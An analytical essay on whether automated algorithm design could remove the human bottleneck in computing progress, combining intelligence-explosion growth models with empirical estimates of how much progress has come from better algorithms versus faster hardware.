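# Whether automating algorithm design could relieve the human bottleneck in information-processing progress

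## The argument that people's ability to devise algorithms limits progress

Progress in information processing comes from faster machines and better algorithms. Many writers on artificial intelligence suspect that the pace at which people devise and judge new algorithms limits progress more than machine speed does. Automated algorithm design might relieve this human bottleneck by using programs, including AI models, to propose, test and improve algorithms with little human work on each candidate.

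An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. For example, the only sure way to find one name in an unordered list of a million is to read from the top, which takes half a million looks on average and a million at worst. If the list is in alphabetical order, a far better algorithm is to check the middle, work out which half the name must be in, and repeat with that half. This takes only about twenty looks, because halving a million twenty times leaves a single name. Sorting the list first takes around 20 million comparisons with a good method, so it saves work only if the list will be searched about forty times or more.

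Computing power is the number of elementary operations (here, looks) that the available machines can carry out in a given time. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computing power, or a better result with the same computing power. A machine a thousand times faster can read through an unordered list of a billion names in the time the old machine took to read a million. If the list is in order, the halving method needs only about thirty looks to search the billion names, even on the old machine. The gain from the algorithm grows with the length of the list, while the gain from the faster machine stays at a factor of a thousand.

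Larger inputs also reveal weaknesses in algorithms outside textbook examples. *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* (Chawla, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) points out that known methods for finding the differences between two documents are fast and use few resources at ordinary lengths, but become slow and need a lot of energy and memory when comparing strands of human DNA.

### The premises

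The argument for a human bottleneck runs as follows.

1. What computers can do depends on how fast they run and on how good their algorithms are.
2. People devise the algorithms.
3. What people can devise at a given moment depends on what earlier computation has shown them.
4. People do not get better or quicker at this work in step with the speed of machines.
5. So faster machines alone do not bring proportionate progress.

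Under this conclusion, a machine ten times faster can still bring some progress, but not ten times as much. The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to leave unstated. If people's output of algorithms rose as fast as machine speed, there would be no bottleneck.

If nobody had any ideas for solving a problem, a computer could still try every possible answer, a method known as brute force. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, observes that brute force is the easiest algorithm to devise and gives exact solutions to very hard problems, but takes too much computation to be practical for all but small cases. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, and suggests that some desirable algorithms may be too complex for people to design at all. This suggestion is speculative, and he concedes that nobody can currently compute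 the measure of difficulty it rests on. If he is right, the second premise describes a limit on which algorithms people can design, as well as on how quickly they design them.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, defended the third and fourth premises in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk with Carl Shulman. He wrote that algorithmic inventions are rare and that extra researchers do not speed them up in proportion. For example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten. Experiments also take time, and the next step has to wait for their results. Sandberg added that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This comparison is loose, since there is no unit for measuring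 a billionfold improvement in intelligence. His point about waiting for results is stronger, because it depends only on the order in which the work must be done.

### The claim that computing power is the real limit

The rival view is that researchers mainly lack computing power, because good algorithms come fairly readily once machines are fast enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec took this side early, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976), which compared the processing power of computers with that of nervous systems. A reply dated seventeen days later survives in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argues that the bottleneck is people's ability to devise algorithms. According to the reply, the AI ideas of the day were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence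 even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. It also claims that the computers of 1976 could already reach that level if "well enough programmed".

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) maintained that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, from his book of the same year, attributes the field's decades of slow progress to advanced AI and robotics systems being stuck at about a million instructions per second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. In *ripples and puddles*, he granted that a shortage of concepts can seem a plausible diagnosis for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

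In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) summarized this outlook in a short argument, versions of which they found in Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. The argument is that cheap hardware will surpass the human brain within several decades, that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the second step. Even Vinge, whose essay *The Singularity* appeared in 1993, thought that devising the software would probably take many false starts and much experimentation, so the hardware would arrive first. The Singularity Institute, a group that studied AI risk, also suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that required new insight.

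A historical correlation between hardware and AI performance cannot show whether people's ability to devise algorithms limits progress, because both sides would expect one. Faster machines run existing algorithms on larger tasks, and they also let researchers try more new algorithms, which is the role computing power plays in the third premise. Sandberg's post lists the evolution of new algorithms as one thing that better hardware makes possible. The two sides disagree about which input is scarcer at a given time, and that can change. For example, if automation supplied plenty of candidate algorithms, researchers might run short of computing power to test them.

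Whether hardware or algorithms are the limit affects how suddenly things could change, which was the main point of the 2010 talk. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further growth will require more machines. If algorithms are the limit, hardware will keep improving while people search for the missing idea. Once someone finds it, there will be enough spare computing power to run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions.

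### Machines that design machines

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, saw no reason why the second premise should stay true. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and such machines to design all the later ones.

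Good did not think the computers of his day were near this point. In remarks collected at organism.earth, he said that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. He also forecast there that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his inference about design does not depend on the date. Its weakness is that it does not specify a rate of improvement. A machine that can design a better machine might produce a slightly better one after ten years, or a much better one after a week. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity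 hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions behind such scenarios lack adequate support.

Several people tried to supply the rates with simple equations, which Sandberg (2010) collected in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Solomonoff's 1985 model comes closest to describing the human bottleneck. It treats the computer science community as a fixed number of people plus a growing number of machines bought with a given budget. The larger the combined community, the faster the price of computing falls. Sandberg's calculation starts when machines reach roughly human ability, with the price halving every four years at first. If spending adds machines equivalent to the whole human community in the first year, the equations reach infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that spending, they take about 21 years, which is less than five times as long, because added machines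 make computing cheaper faster, and the same budget then buys even more machines.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more cautious than his reputation suggests. In his model, computing speed V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, so both grow exponentially but never become infinite. Kurzweil then added spending on computation that itself grows exponentially, which gives a double exponential, meaning growth whose rate also grows exponentially. Sandberg cites *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) for the model, and Sandberg's version matches in substance the equations in an appendix to Kurzweil's later book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

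### A toy model

Moravec's version is better for seeing what automation would change, because it treats human and machine contributions separately. It comes from Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Let W be knowledge and V the speed of computing, starting from W = 0 and V = 1 at time t = 0. Moravec set

V = e^W,

where e is about 2.718. Each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. His reason was that independent innovations multiply one another: a sorting method that halves the work and a chip layout that doubles the number of operations together give a fourfold gain. (V therefore counts useful speed, with better algorithms included.)

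Suppose that people produce all the knowledge, W, at a constant rate, W′ = 1. Then W = t and speed, V, equals e^t, so speed doubles every 0.69 units of time. Progress is exponential even though machines contribute nothing to research, but the human bottleneck keeps the doubling time from getting shorter.

Now suppose that machines produce the knowledge, in proportion to their speed, so that W′ = V = e^W. Moving W to one side gives e^(−W) dW = dt. Adding up both sides from the start gives 1 − e^(−W) = t, and therefore

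V = 1/(1 − t).

| Time t | Speed if people add the knowledge, e^t | Speed if machines add it, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | infinite |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first half of the period. They separate because each doubling in the machine case takes half as long as the last (0.5 units of time, then 0.25, then 0.125), so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. Moravec's note gives the same curve as V = −1/t, with time shifted so that V becomes infinite at t = 0. He considered it most realistic to assume that people keep working alongside the machines, which gives W′ = 1 + V. From the same starting point, V then becomes infinite after 0.69 units of time instead of one.

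No real speed becomes infinite. Sandberg treats a prediction of infinite speed as physicists treat infinities in theories of gravity, as a sign that the model no longer applies. It is useful to ask how long the curve fits before that point, and the model's omissions affect the answer.

Moravec judged V = e^W "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge also takes computing power. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed and found that many still gave an infinite value, though V = W gives only an ordinary exponential. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) located the border between these outcomes more exactly. If knowledge grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to the power 1.1, it becomes infinite at t = 10; at a power of exactly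 1, it never does. The outcome therefore depends on small differences in an exponent that nobody has measured well. Better algorithms may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

The argument also leaves out time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, draws attention to the generation time, which is the time needed for one round of designing a system, building it and using it to design the next. Growth towards infinity requires this time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least a week because a training run or a test has to finish, real progress must fall behind the curve 1/(1 − t), however large the gain from each round.

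The most important gap for the human bottleneck is in the equation W′ = V, which turns machine speed directly into knowledge. A fast machine that runs a poor algorithm on a pointless problem adds no knowledge, and someone or something has to choose the problem and recognise a good answer. Using W′ = V means assuming that machines can do this, but the argument about the bottleneck is over whether they can.

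### Three degrees of relief

How far automation could relieve the bottleneck depends on which parts of the work people still do. In order of increasing automation, machines can assist designers, design algorithms to meet a goal that people have made clear, or run the whole search.

Software has long assisted people with technical work. Vinge's *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, another version of his essay, mentions programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which free people from most low-level drudgery. Kurzweil described on the website Edge how the designers of a computer set some high-level parameters and leave twelve levels of intermediate design to software. AI models that help write code are also this kind of assistance, as long as a person decides what the code should do and how.

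When an algorithm has a clear goal, a machine can take over the inventive step of designing it. People state the problem and supply an evaluator, a program or procedure that scores candidate algorithms without human judgment. The machine then proposes candidates and improves on the best. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites early cases from 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and from 2022, when others used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). People still have to pick the problem, build the evaluator and check that a high score reflects what they wanted.

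A machine that runs the whole search also takes over deciding which problems are worth working on, what would count as success and which surprising results to follow up. This is the machine that Good had in mind, and the only one of the three to which W′ = V could apply. Forethought's paper uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, so a report that a company has achieved it in this sense is little evidence of how much of the bottleneck is left.

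A small change to the toy model shows how the remaining human share of the work limits progress. Suppose each unit of knowledge takes one unit of time when people do everything, and machines then take over half of the work. However fast the machines are, people still need half a unit of time for their part, so knowledge can grow at most twice as fast. If machines take over nine tenths, the limit is ten times; at 99 per cent it is a hundred times. In each case, speed still follows an ordinary exponential in the long run, with a shorter doubling time. The limit disappears only when no step has to wait for a person. The calculation is crude because it assumes a fixed mix of steps done one after another, and in practice people would rearrange their work around whatever machines do easily. Even so, it shows that reducing the human share speeds progress up by some multiple, while progress can feed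 on itself only if that share is removed entirely.

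## How much progress has come from better algorithms and how much from faster machines

Moravec's V, or useful speed, reflects both better algorithms and faster machines. To measure them separately, researchers fix a task and a standard of success, then work out how many elementary operations the old and new algorithms each need. The algorithmic gain is the old count divided by the new one. The hardware gain is how many times more operations the newer machine carries out in the same time, or for the same money. The total gain is the product of the two.

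In a well-known example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a roughly 43-million-fold speedup. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count doublings. Faster processors supplied about ten doublings and better algorithms a little over fifteen, or about 60 per cent of the progress.

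In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president cited this case when it claimed that algorithms had improved performance far more than processors had. Sherry and Thompson object in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* that the evidence is a single case study and that nobody knows whether such problems are typical.

### Six domains in 2013

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that, across several kinds of problem, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Chess programs gained about fifty points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and faster machines accounted for about half of that. Go programs showed a similar split. Grace could not separate the effects of algorithms and hardware in factoring large numbers, where the record grew by about 5.5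 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* reproduces the main findings.

Choosing cases with hindsight makes progress look faster. In competitions, programs for Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true) improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year, but surveys that picked their test problems afterwards showed much faster improvement. Grötschel's example may well have the same bias, since people tend to retell impressive cases. Grace's figures predate most of the progress in machine learning, and AI Impacts has low confidence in the overall estimate.

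### A survey of textbook algorithms

To avoid hand-picking cases, Sherry and Thompson took the problems that textbook authors had thought important enough to discuss, using 57 textbooks from eleven fields of computing, and traced the history of each problem through 1,137 research papers. They found 128 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for solving one problem exactly. The sorting family, for example, has 25 members. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with input size.

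As with searching a list, the gain from a better sorting method depends on the size of the input. Comparing every pair in a list of n names takes about n²/2 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts short stretches of the list and then merges them, takes about n log₂ n. The gain is n/(2 log₂ n), which rises almost in proportion to the length of the list. The table compares this gain with what Sherry and Thompson found across 125 algorithm families at the same problem sizes.

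| Problem size | Gain from merge sort | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 50-fold | 17% | 6% |
| 1 million | 25,000-fold | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 17-million-fold | 45% | 28% |

Hardware became about 50,000 times faster between 1978 and 2017 on the processor tests that Sherry and Thompson used, or about 32 per cent a year. The median algorithm family improved slightly less than hardware for problems with a billion items, and overtook it only at about 1.23 trillion items.

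Improvement varied widely around these medians. Just under half of the families barely improved, even for large inputs, while 13 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. In that fast group, the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not. If an algorithm has to try every subset of 100 items, it needs about 10³⁰ steps, and a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million for the same 100 items, a reduction that no plausible improvement in hardware could match.

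The published version of the survey has slightly different counts. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) reports that 43 per cent of 113 families at least kept pace with Moore's Law (a doubling of hardware performance about every two years) on large problems, and 14 per cent vastly outpaced it.

This way of counting steps ignores constant factors, which could skew the results. A fast matrix multiplication method from 1990, for example, has such large constants that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. But when they included constants for the 62 per cent of families where they could, the results hardly changed. A more serious limit is that the survey covers only exact solutions, so it leaves out approximate methods, and also machine learning, where success is a matter of degree.

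Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, whereas Grace found fairly smooth improvement. Both can be right because Grace tracked the performance of whole programs, which combine many small changes, while Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. In the 1970s, researchers created 25 new algorithm families and made such improvements in 30 per cent of the existing ones, but both rates later fell. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy improvements may have run out, or that approximate methods took over, but their data cannot show which.

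### Chess and the choice of reference point

Even for a single task, the split depends on the level of performance used for the comparison. In 1995, the program Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship. By a rough estimate, the algorithms of Stockfish 8, from about two decades later, could have matched Fritz on 1995 machines with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Machines from two decades later, running 1995 algorithms, could have matched Fritz for less than a thousandth of the cost. At Fritz's level of play, hardware therefore mattered more, with at least ten doublings against fewer than six from algorithms.

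If the standard is instead the playing strength of 2015, almost all the progress seems to come from algorithms, because Fritz's algorithms could not in practice have reached that strength on any amount of hardware. Both calculations use the same programs and machines.

An unchanged chess program gains less and less from each further increase in computing power. To reach a low playing strength, an old program needs a modest multiple of the computing power a new one needs, but that multiple grows enormously as the old program's improvement levels off. Old algorithms therefore cannot make good use of modern machines. Modern programs also depend on modern hardware, because they may need more memory than an old computer has.

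The sorting example shows the same effect in exact numbers. If machines become a thousand times faster and merge sort replaces comparing every pair of names, the algorithm supplies 36 per cent of the doublings for a thousand names, 59 per cent for a million and 71 per cent for a billion. Any single figure for the share due to algorithms therefore holds only for a particular problem size or level of performance, even if the source doesn't mention it.

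### The falling price of AI

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, has fallen about 13-fold a year. The researchers used five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games, and looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

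Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the research, explains that these cost figures assume a user who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. It also notes that companies may train models specifically for the tests, which would exaggerate the fall in costs.

Better algorithms account for only part of the decline in prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar fall, of about five- to tenfold a year, from April 2024 onwards. To filter out changes in profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to running costs. Dividing the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,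 Tadepalli (2026) puts the hardware part at about 1.3-fold a year and gives the algorithmic part a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold on GPQA Diamond.

If these factors also hold for Epoch AI's figure, the yearly fall divides roughly as follows:

13 ≈ 3 (algorithms) × 1.3 (hardware) × 3.3 (everything else).

Better algorithms account for a little over 40 per cent of the fall, measured in doublings, and cheaper hardware for about 10 per cent. The calculation is rough because the two studies cover different periods and models.

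The remaining factor of 3.3 probably includes changes in pricing. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, although they did not test this.

Another cause, according to Tadepalli, is that developers can spend more computing power on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. This moves some of the computation from use to training, so the saving per question overstates the overall efficiency gain. Makers of open-weight models can do this too, so the threefold algorithmic figure probably includes some of this shift.

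That figure may also include some hardware progress. Gundlach and colleagues divided by the price of computing power, but better memory, for instance, can make chips more useful without increasing the number of operations they carry out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

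### Training language models

Researchers usually measure progress in training algorithms by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and others estimated from 231 models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Tadepalli quotes a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time.

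Models soon reach top marks on any single benchmark, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with extra computing power, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

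The estimate is fragile because k is in the exponent. If extra computing power seems to help only a little, the equation attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms. The central estimate was a 4-, 5- or 20-fold gain a year, depending on which of Meta's three model families k came from, and the full range was from no gain to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

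The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts yearly growth at two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency and about fivefold for the computing power used in the largest training runs. On those numbers, algorithms supplied between 30 and 53 per cent of the doublings. Most of the other doublings came from companies spending more on training, not from faster machines. If hardware gives about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year, then higher spending accounts for nearly a fourfold yearly increase.

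The reference point changes the answer for AI as well as for chess. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient in about ten years. Their own reconstruction gave a gain of about 3,360-fold for a training run of the size typical of notable models in 2023, but less than 100-fold for small runs, because most of the gain grew with the computing power used. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, they thought the gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law would give over ten years.

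The same paper then considers a series of modern language models, each trained with more computing power than the last. All of them use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each input. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, grows by about 63 per cent a year. Their advantage over the Transformer, the standard modern design, stays at about twofold, so progress measured against it is zero. The advantage over LSTMs can therefore keep growing as computing power increases, even if nobody invents anything new during the series.

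Tadepalli pooled four estimates into a single figure, giving half the weight to the one based on the price of running models. The result corresponds to about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5- to 7.5-fold. One of the four counts only gains that do not depend on scale and comes to about 9 per cent a year. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, suggests about 1.6-fold a year at a fixed small size. A gain of two- to threefold a year is a reasonable central guess for large language models, but the same gain should not be expected at every scale.

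### What the split says about scarcity

Better algorithms have clearly mattered, since modern machines running the algorithms of 1995 could not play chess at today's level. But a large contribution from algorithms does not show that human ingenuity was the limit. Whether ingenuity or computing power was scarcer depends on how much faster progress would have been with a little more of one and the same amount of the other.

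Two laboratories could both make their algorithms three times more efficient each year and report the same split between algorithms and hardware, even if only one had a human bottleneck. In the laboratory with the human bottleneck, researchers have few ideas and can test each one the same day. In the other, they have plenty of ideas but wait months for a free machine. More computing power would help the second laboratory produce better algorithms sooner, and its records would count the result as algorithmic progress.

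Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues point out that the computing power used for notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Since many algorithmic gains increase with scale, the steady yearly improvement in algorithms could owe more to this growth in computing power than to a steady supply of new ideas.

A small contribution from algorithms does not show that ideas were plentiful, either. Sherry and Thompson give several possible reasons why almost half of the families they studied barely improved. Some may have received little attention, some may already have the best algorithm that mathematics allows, and others may still be too hard for anyone to solve efficiently. Measured progress is close to zero in each case. More researchers might help with a neglected problem and perhaps with a hard one, but not with a problem that already has its best algorithm.

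*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a strict cap, such as the total used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2 or a limit of eight modern AI chips. This suggests that something other than computing power held back many of these ideas. However, the catalogue includes only innovations that developers adopted. Researchers also used computing power on ideas that failed, and they could not have known in advance which ones to skip.

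## Why new algorithms depend on earlier computation

People can work out some algorithms entirely on paper. For example, counting the steps proves that merge sort beats comparing every pair of names. Most of the methods behind modern AI have no such proof, and researchers know that one way of training a network beats another because they have run both. For these methods, it is close to literally true that what people can devise depends on what they have learned from earlier computation, which is the third premise of the bottleneck argument.

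### What earlier runs provide

Researchers use experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones, and the inventors' own estimates are a poor substitute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues retested several well-known improvements to language models and found that the original papers usually reported much larger gains than later comparisons showed.

It is also hard to predict how improvements combine. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern Transformer with older equivalents. Based on tests of one component at a time, the four modern versions together should have made training about 3.4 times as efficient, but they made it only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because nothing around it fits. So a designer with ten promising changes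 cannot find their combined effect by testing each one separately and multiplying the results. The combinations must also be tested, and more computing power lets researchers do more of this testing, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Larger runs can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in small ones. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in computing power required about 3.5 times as much data. Under a rule DeepMind published in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, the same increase required about ten times as much. Researchers later traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small models used in its experiments, because the two rules work about equally well at those sizes. Gundlach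 and colleagues calculated that following the old rule at the scale of leading models in 2025 would waste nearly nine tenths of the computing power.

Some problems appear only on large machines, even if solving them takes little computation. Barnett found that a quarter of the 36 innovations in his catalogue took a negligible number of operations to develop, often because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. One of them, ZeRO, spreads a model's training over many chips. Its developers tested it on hardware equivalent to about fifty modern AI chips. Someone with a single chip could not have tested it properly and would have had little reason to think of it.

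Earlier computation also produces tools for developing new algorithms. To train a neural network, a program must calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would affect the error. According to *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, people used to derive the formulas for this by hand for each family of models, which was slow and error-prone, until the software library Theano and its successors automated the work. Better methods of searching for good training settings have often cut the computation needed tenfold compared with trying every combination on a grid. Trained language models now help to train other models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feedback loop" for any arrangement like these, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and observes that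 AI has had such loops for a long time.

### Work that has to happen in order

The study by Gundlach and colleagues shows how researchers use one result to choose what to try next. They first tested individual improvements on a small model. The gains totaled less than tenfold, far too little to explain the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had estimated. Only this shortfall led them to ask whether some gains grow with scale.

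The experiments on that question had to run in stages. For each type of network, the team first tried eight learning rates (how far each training step adjusts the parameters) at eleven model sizes. These 88 short runs could happen in parallel, but the main runs had to wait for their results, which were used to fit a formula that set the main runs' learning rates. Each full set then took about twelve hours. With more chips, the team could have finished each stage sooner, but they would still have had to run the stages in order.

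Searching an ordered list shows how much extra machines can help when each step depends on earlier results. Finding one name in a million by repeatedly halving the list takes 20 checks, which must be done in sequence because each result determines where to check next. If nine machines check names at the same time, spaced evenly through what remains of the list, each round narrows the search to a tenth, and the search takes six rounds. With 999 machines, it takes two. About a thousand times as much equipment therefore makes the search ten times faster, while the total number of checks rises from 20 to nearly 2,000. Finishing in a single round would require checking practically every name.

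Research is less orderly than a sorted list, but the same trade-off applies whenever results guide the next choice. Between rounds, someone has to read the results and decide what to run next. If a program did this, the next round wouldn't have to wait for a person, but it would still have to wait for the previous run to finish. Good judgement also reduces the number of rounds, because a researcher who guesses well starts with fewer options to test.

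A new algorithm can also depend on computation done in earlier projects. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. This estimate excludes the earlier research that the inventors built on, some of which had to be done first.

### Hanson's question

If new algorithms depend on earlier computation, faster hardware should speed up algorithmic progress. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson argued that it does. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, faster progress than in almost any other useful technology, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate within a factor of two of that. Hanson's argument started from this similarity, which is surprising because huge, tightly coordinated companies make hardware, while algorithms come more from many small groups of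 specialists who watch and copy one another.

Hanson considered four explanations:

- Both are digital technologies, which lend themselves to formal reasoning. But many other digital technologies have improved much more slowly.
- Both kinds of specialist use software, so better software could drive both. But people in the two fields do not usually give it much of the credit.
- Better algorithms make each new generation of hardware possible. This was not how Hanson had heard the history of hardware told.
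- There are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but most are hard to explore on limited hardware. Faster machines let people try more of them, and some turn out to beat the best existing method.

He favoured the last. He later added a variant in which people already know the better algorithms but cannot use them yet because the set-up overhead is too high on small machines.

Single processors had stopped getting faster at the old rate, while parallel machines, which do many things at once, were still improving quickly. If hardware drives algorithms, as Hanson proposed, then parallel algorithms should keep improving as before, and algorithms that must work one step at a time should improve more slowly. Hanson also expected progress in parallel algorithms to slow once power limits slowed progress in parallel hardware. He concluded that funding hardware research does more good than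 funding algorithm research, and that self-improving algorithms are less likely to bring huge gains.

Some third factor might drive both, such as how fast researchers communicate, how fast people learn, how fast the economy grows or how quickly users adopt new technology. But these factors affect nearly every technology, and nearly every other technology has improved far more slowly. A factor confined to computing, such as the money and talented graduates flowing into the industry, would avoid this problem, and Hanson's coincidence does not rule it out.

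The coincidence is also weaker than it looked in 2013. Rates of improvement varied so widely in Sherry and Thompson's survey that the match with hardware holds at best on average. Their data also fit the prediction poorly, because new improvements in the number of steps became less frequent after the 1970s, decades before gains in single-processor speed slowed. But people mostly find such improvements on paper, where hardware should matter least. AI training is a fairer test because it runs in parallel and depends on experiments, and its algorithms have indeed kept improving alongside parallel chips. Separating Hanson's explanation from a third factor would require knowing how fast training algorithms would have improved if hardware had stayed the same.

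### Improvements that grow with scale

Researchers have come closest to answering this by measuring how an algorithm's benefit changes with the size of the training run. An improvement is scale-independent if its efficiency gain is the same at every scale, and scale-dependent if the gain grows with the computing power used.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for the difference in small versions of the language model GPT-2. Several of the changes they tested affect attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others. Multi-query attention saves memory by making parallel parts of attention share some of their data, and sparse attention considers only some of the earlier words. Of the other changes, layer normalisation keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range, and rotary position encoding represents word order.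 The team trained every version for the same number of steps and recorded how quickly it reached the loss of the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
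| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |

A researcher with only the smaller model would have rejected multi-query attention and kept layer normalisation. At the larger size, multi-query attention had almost caught up. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that multi-query attention depends on scale and that layer normalisation does not.

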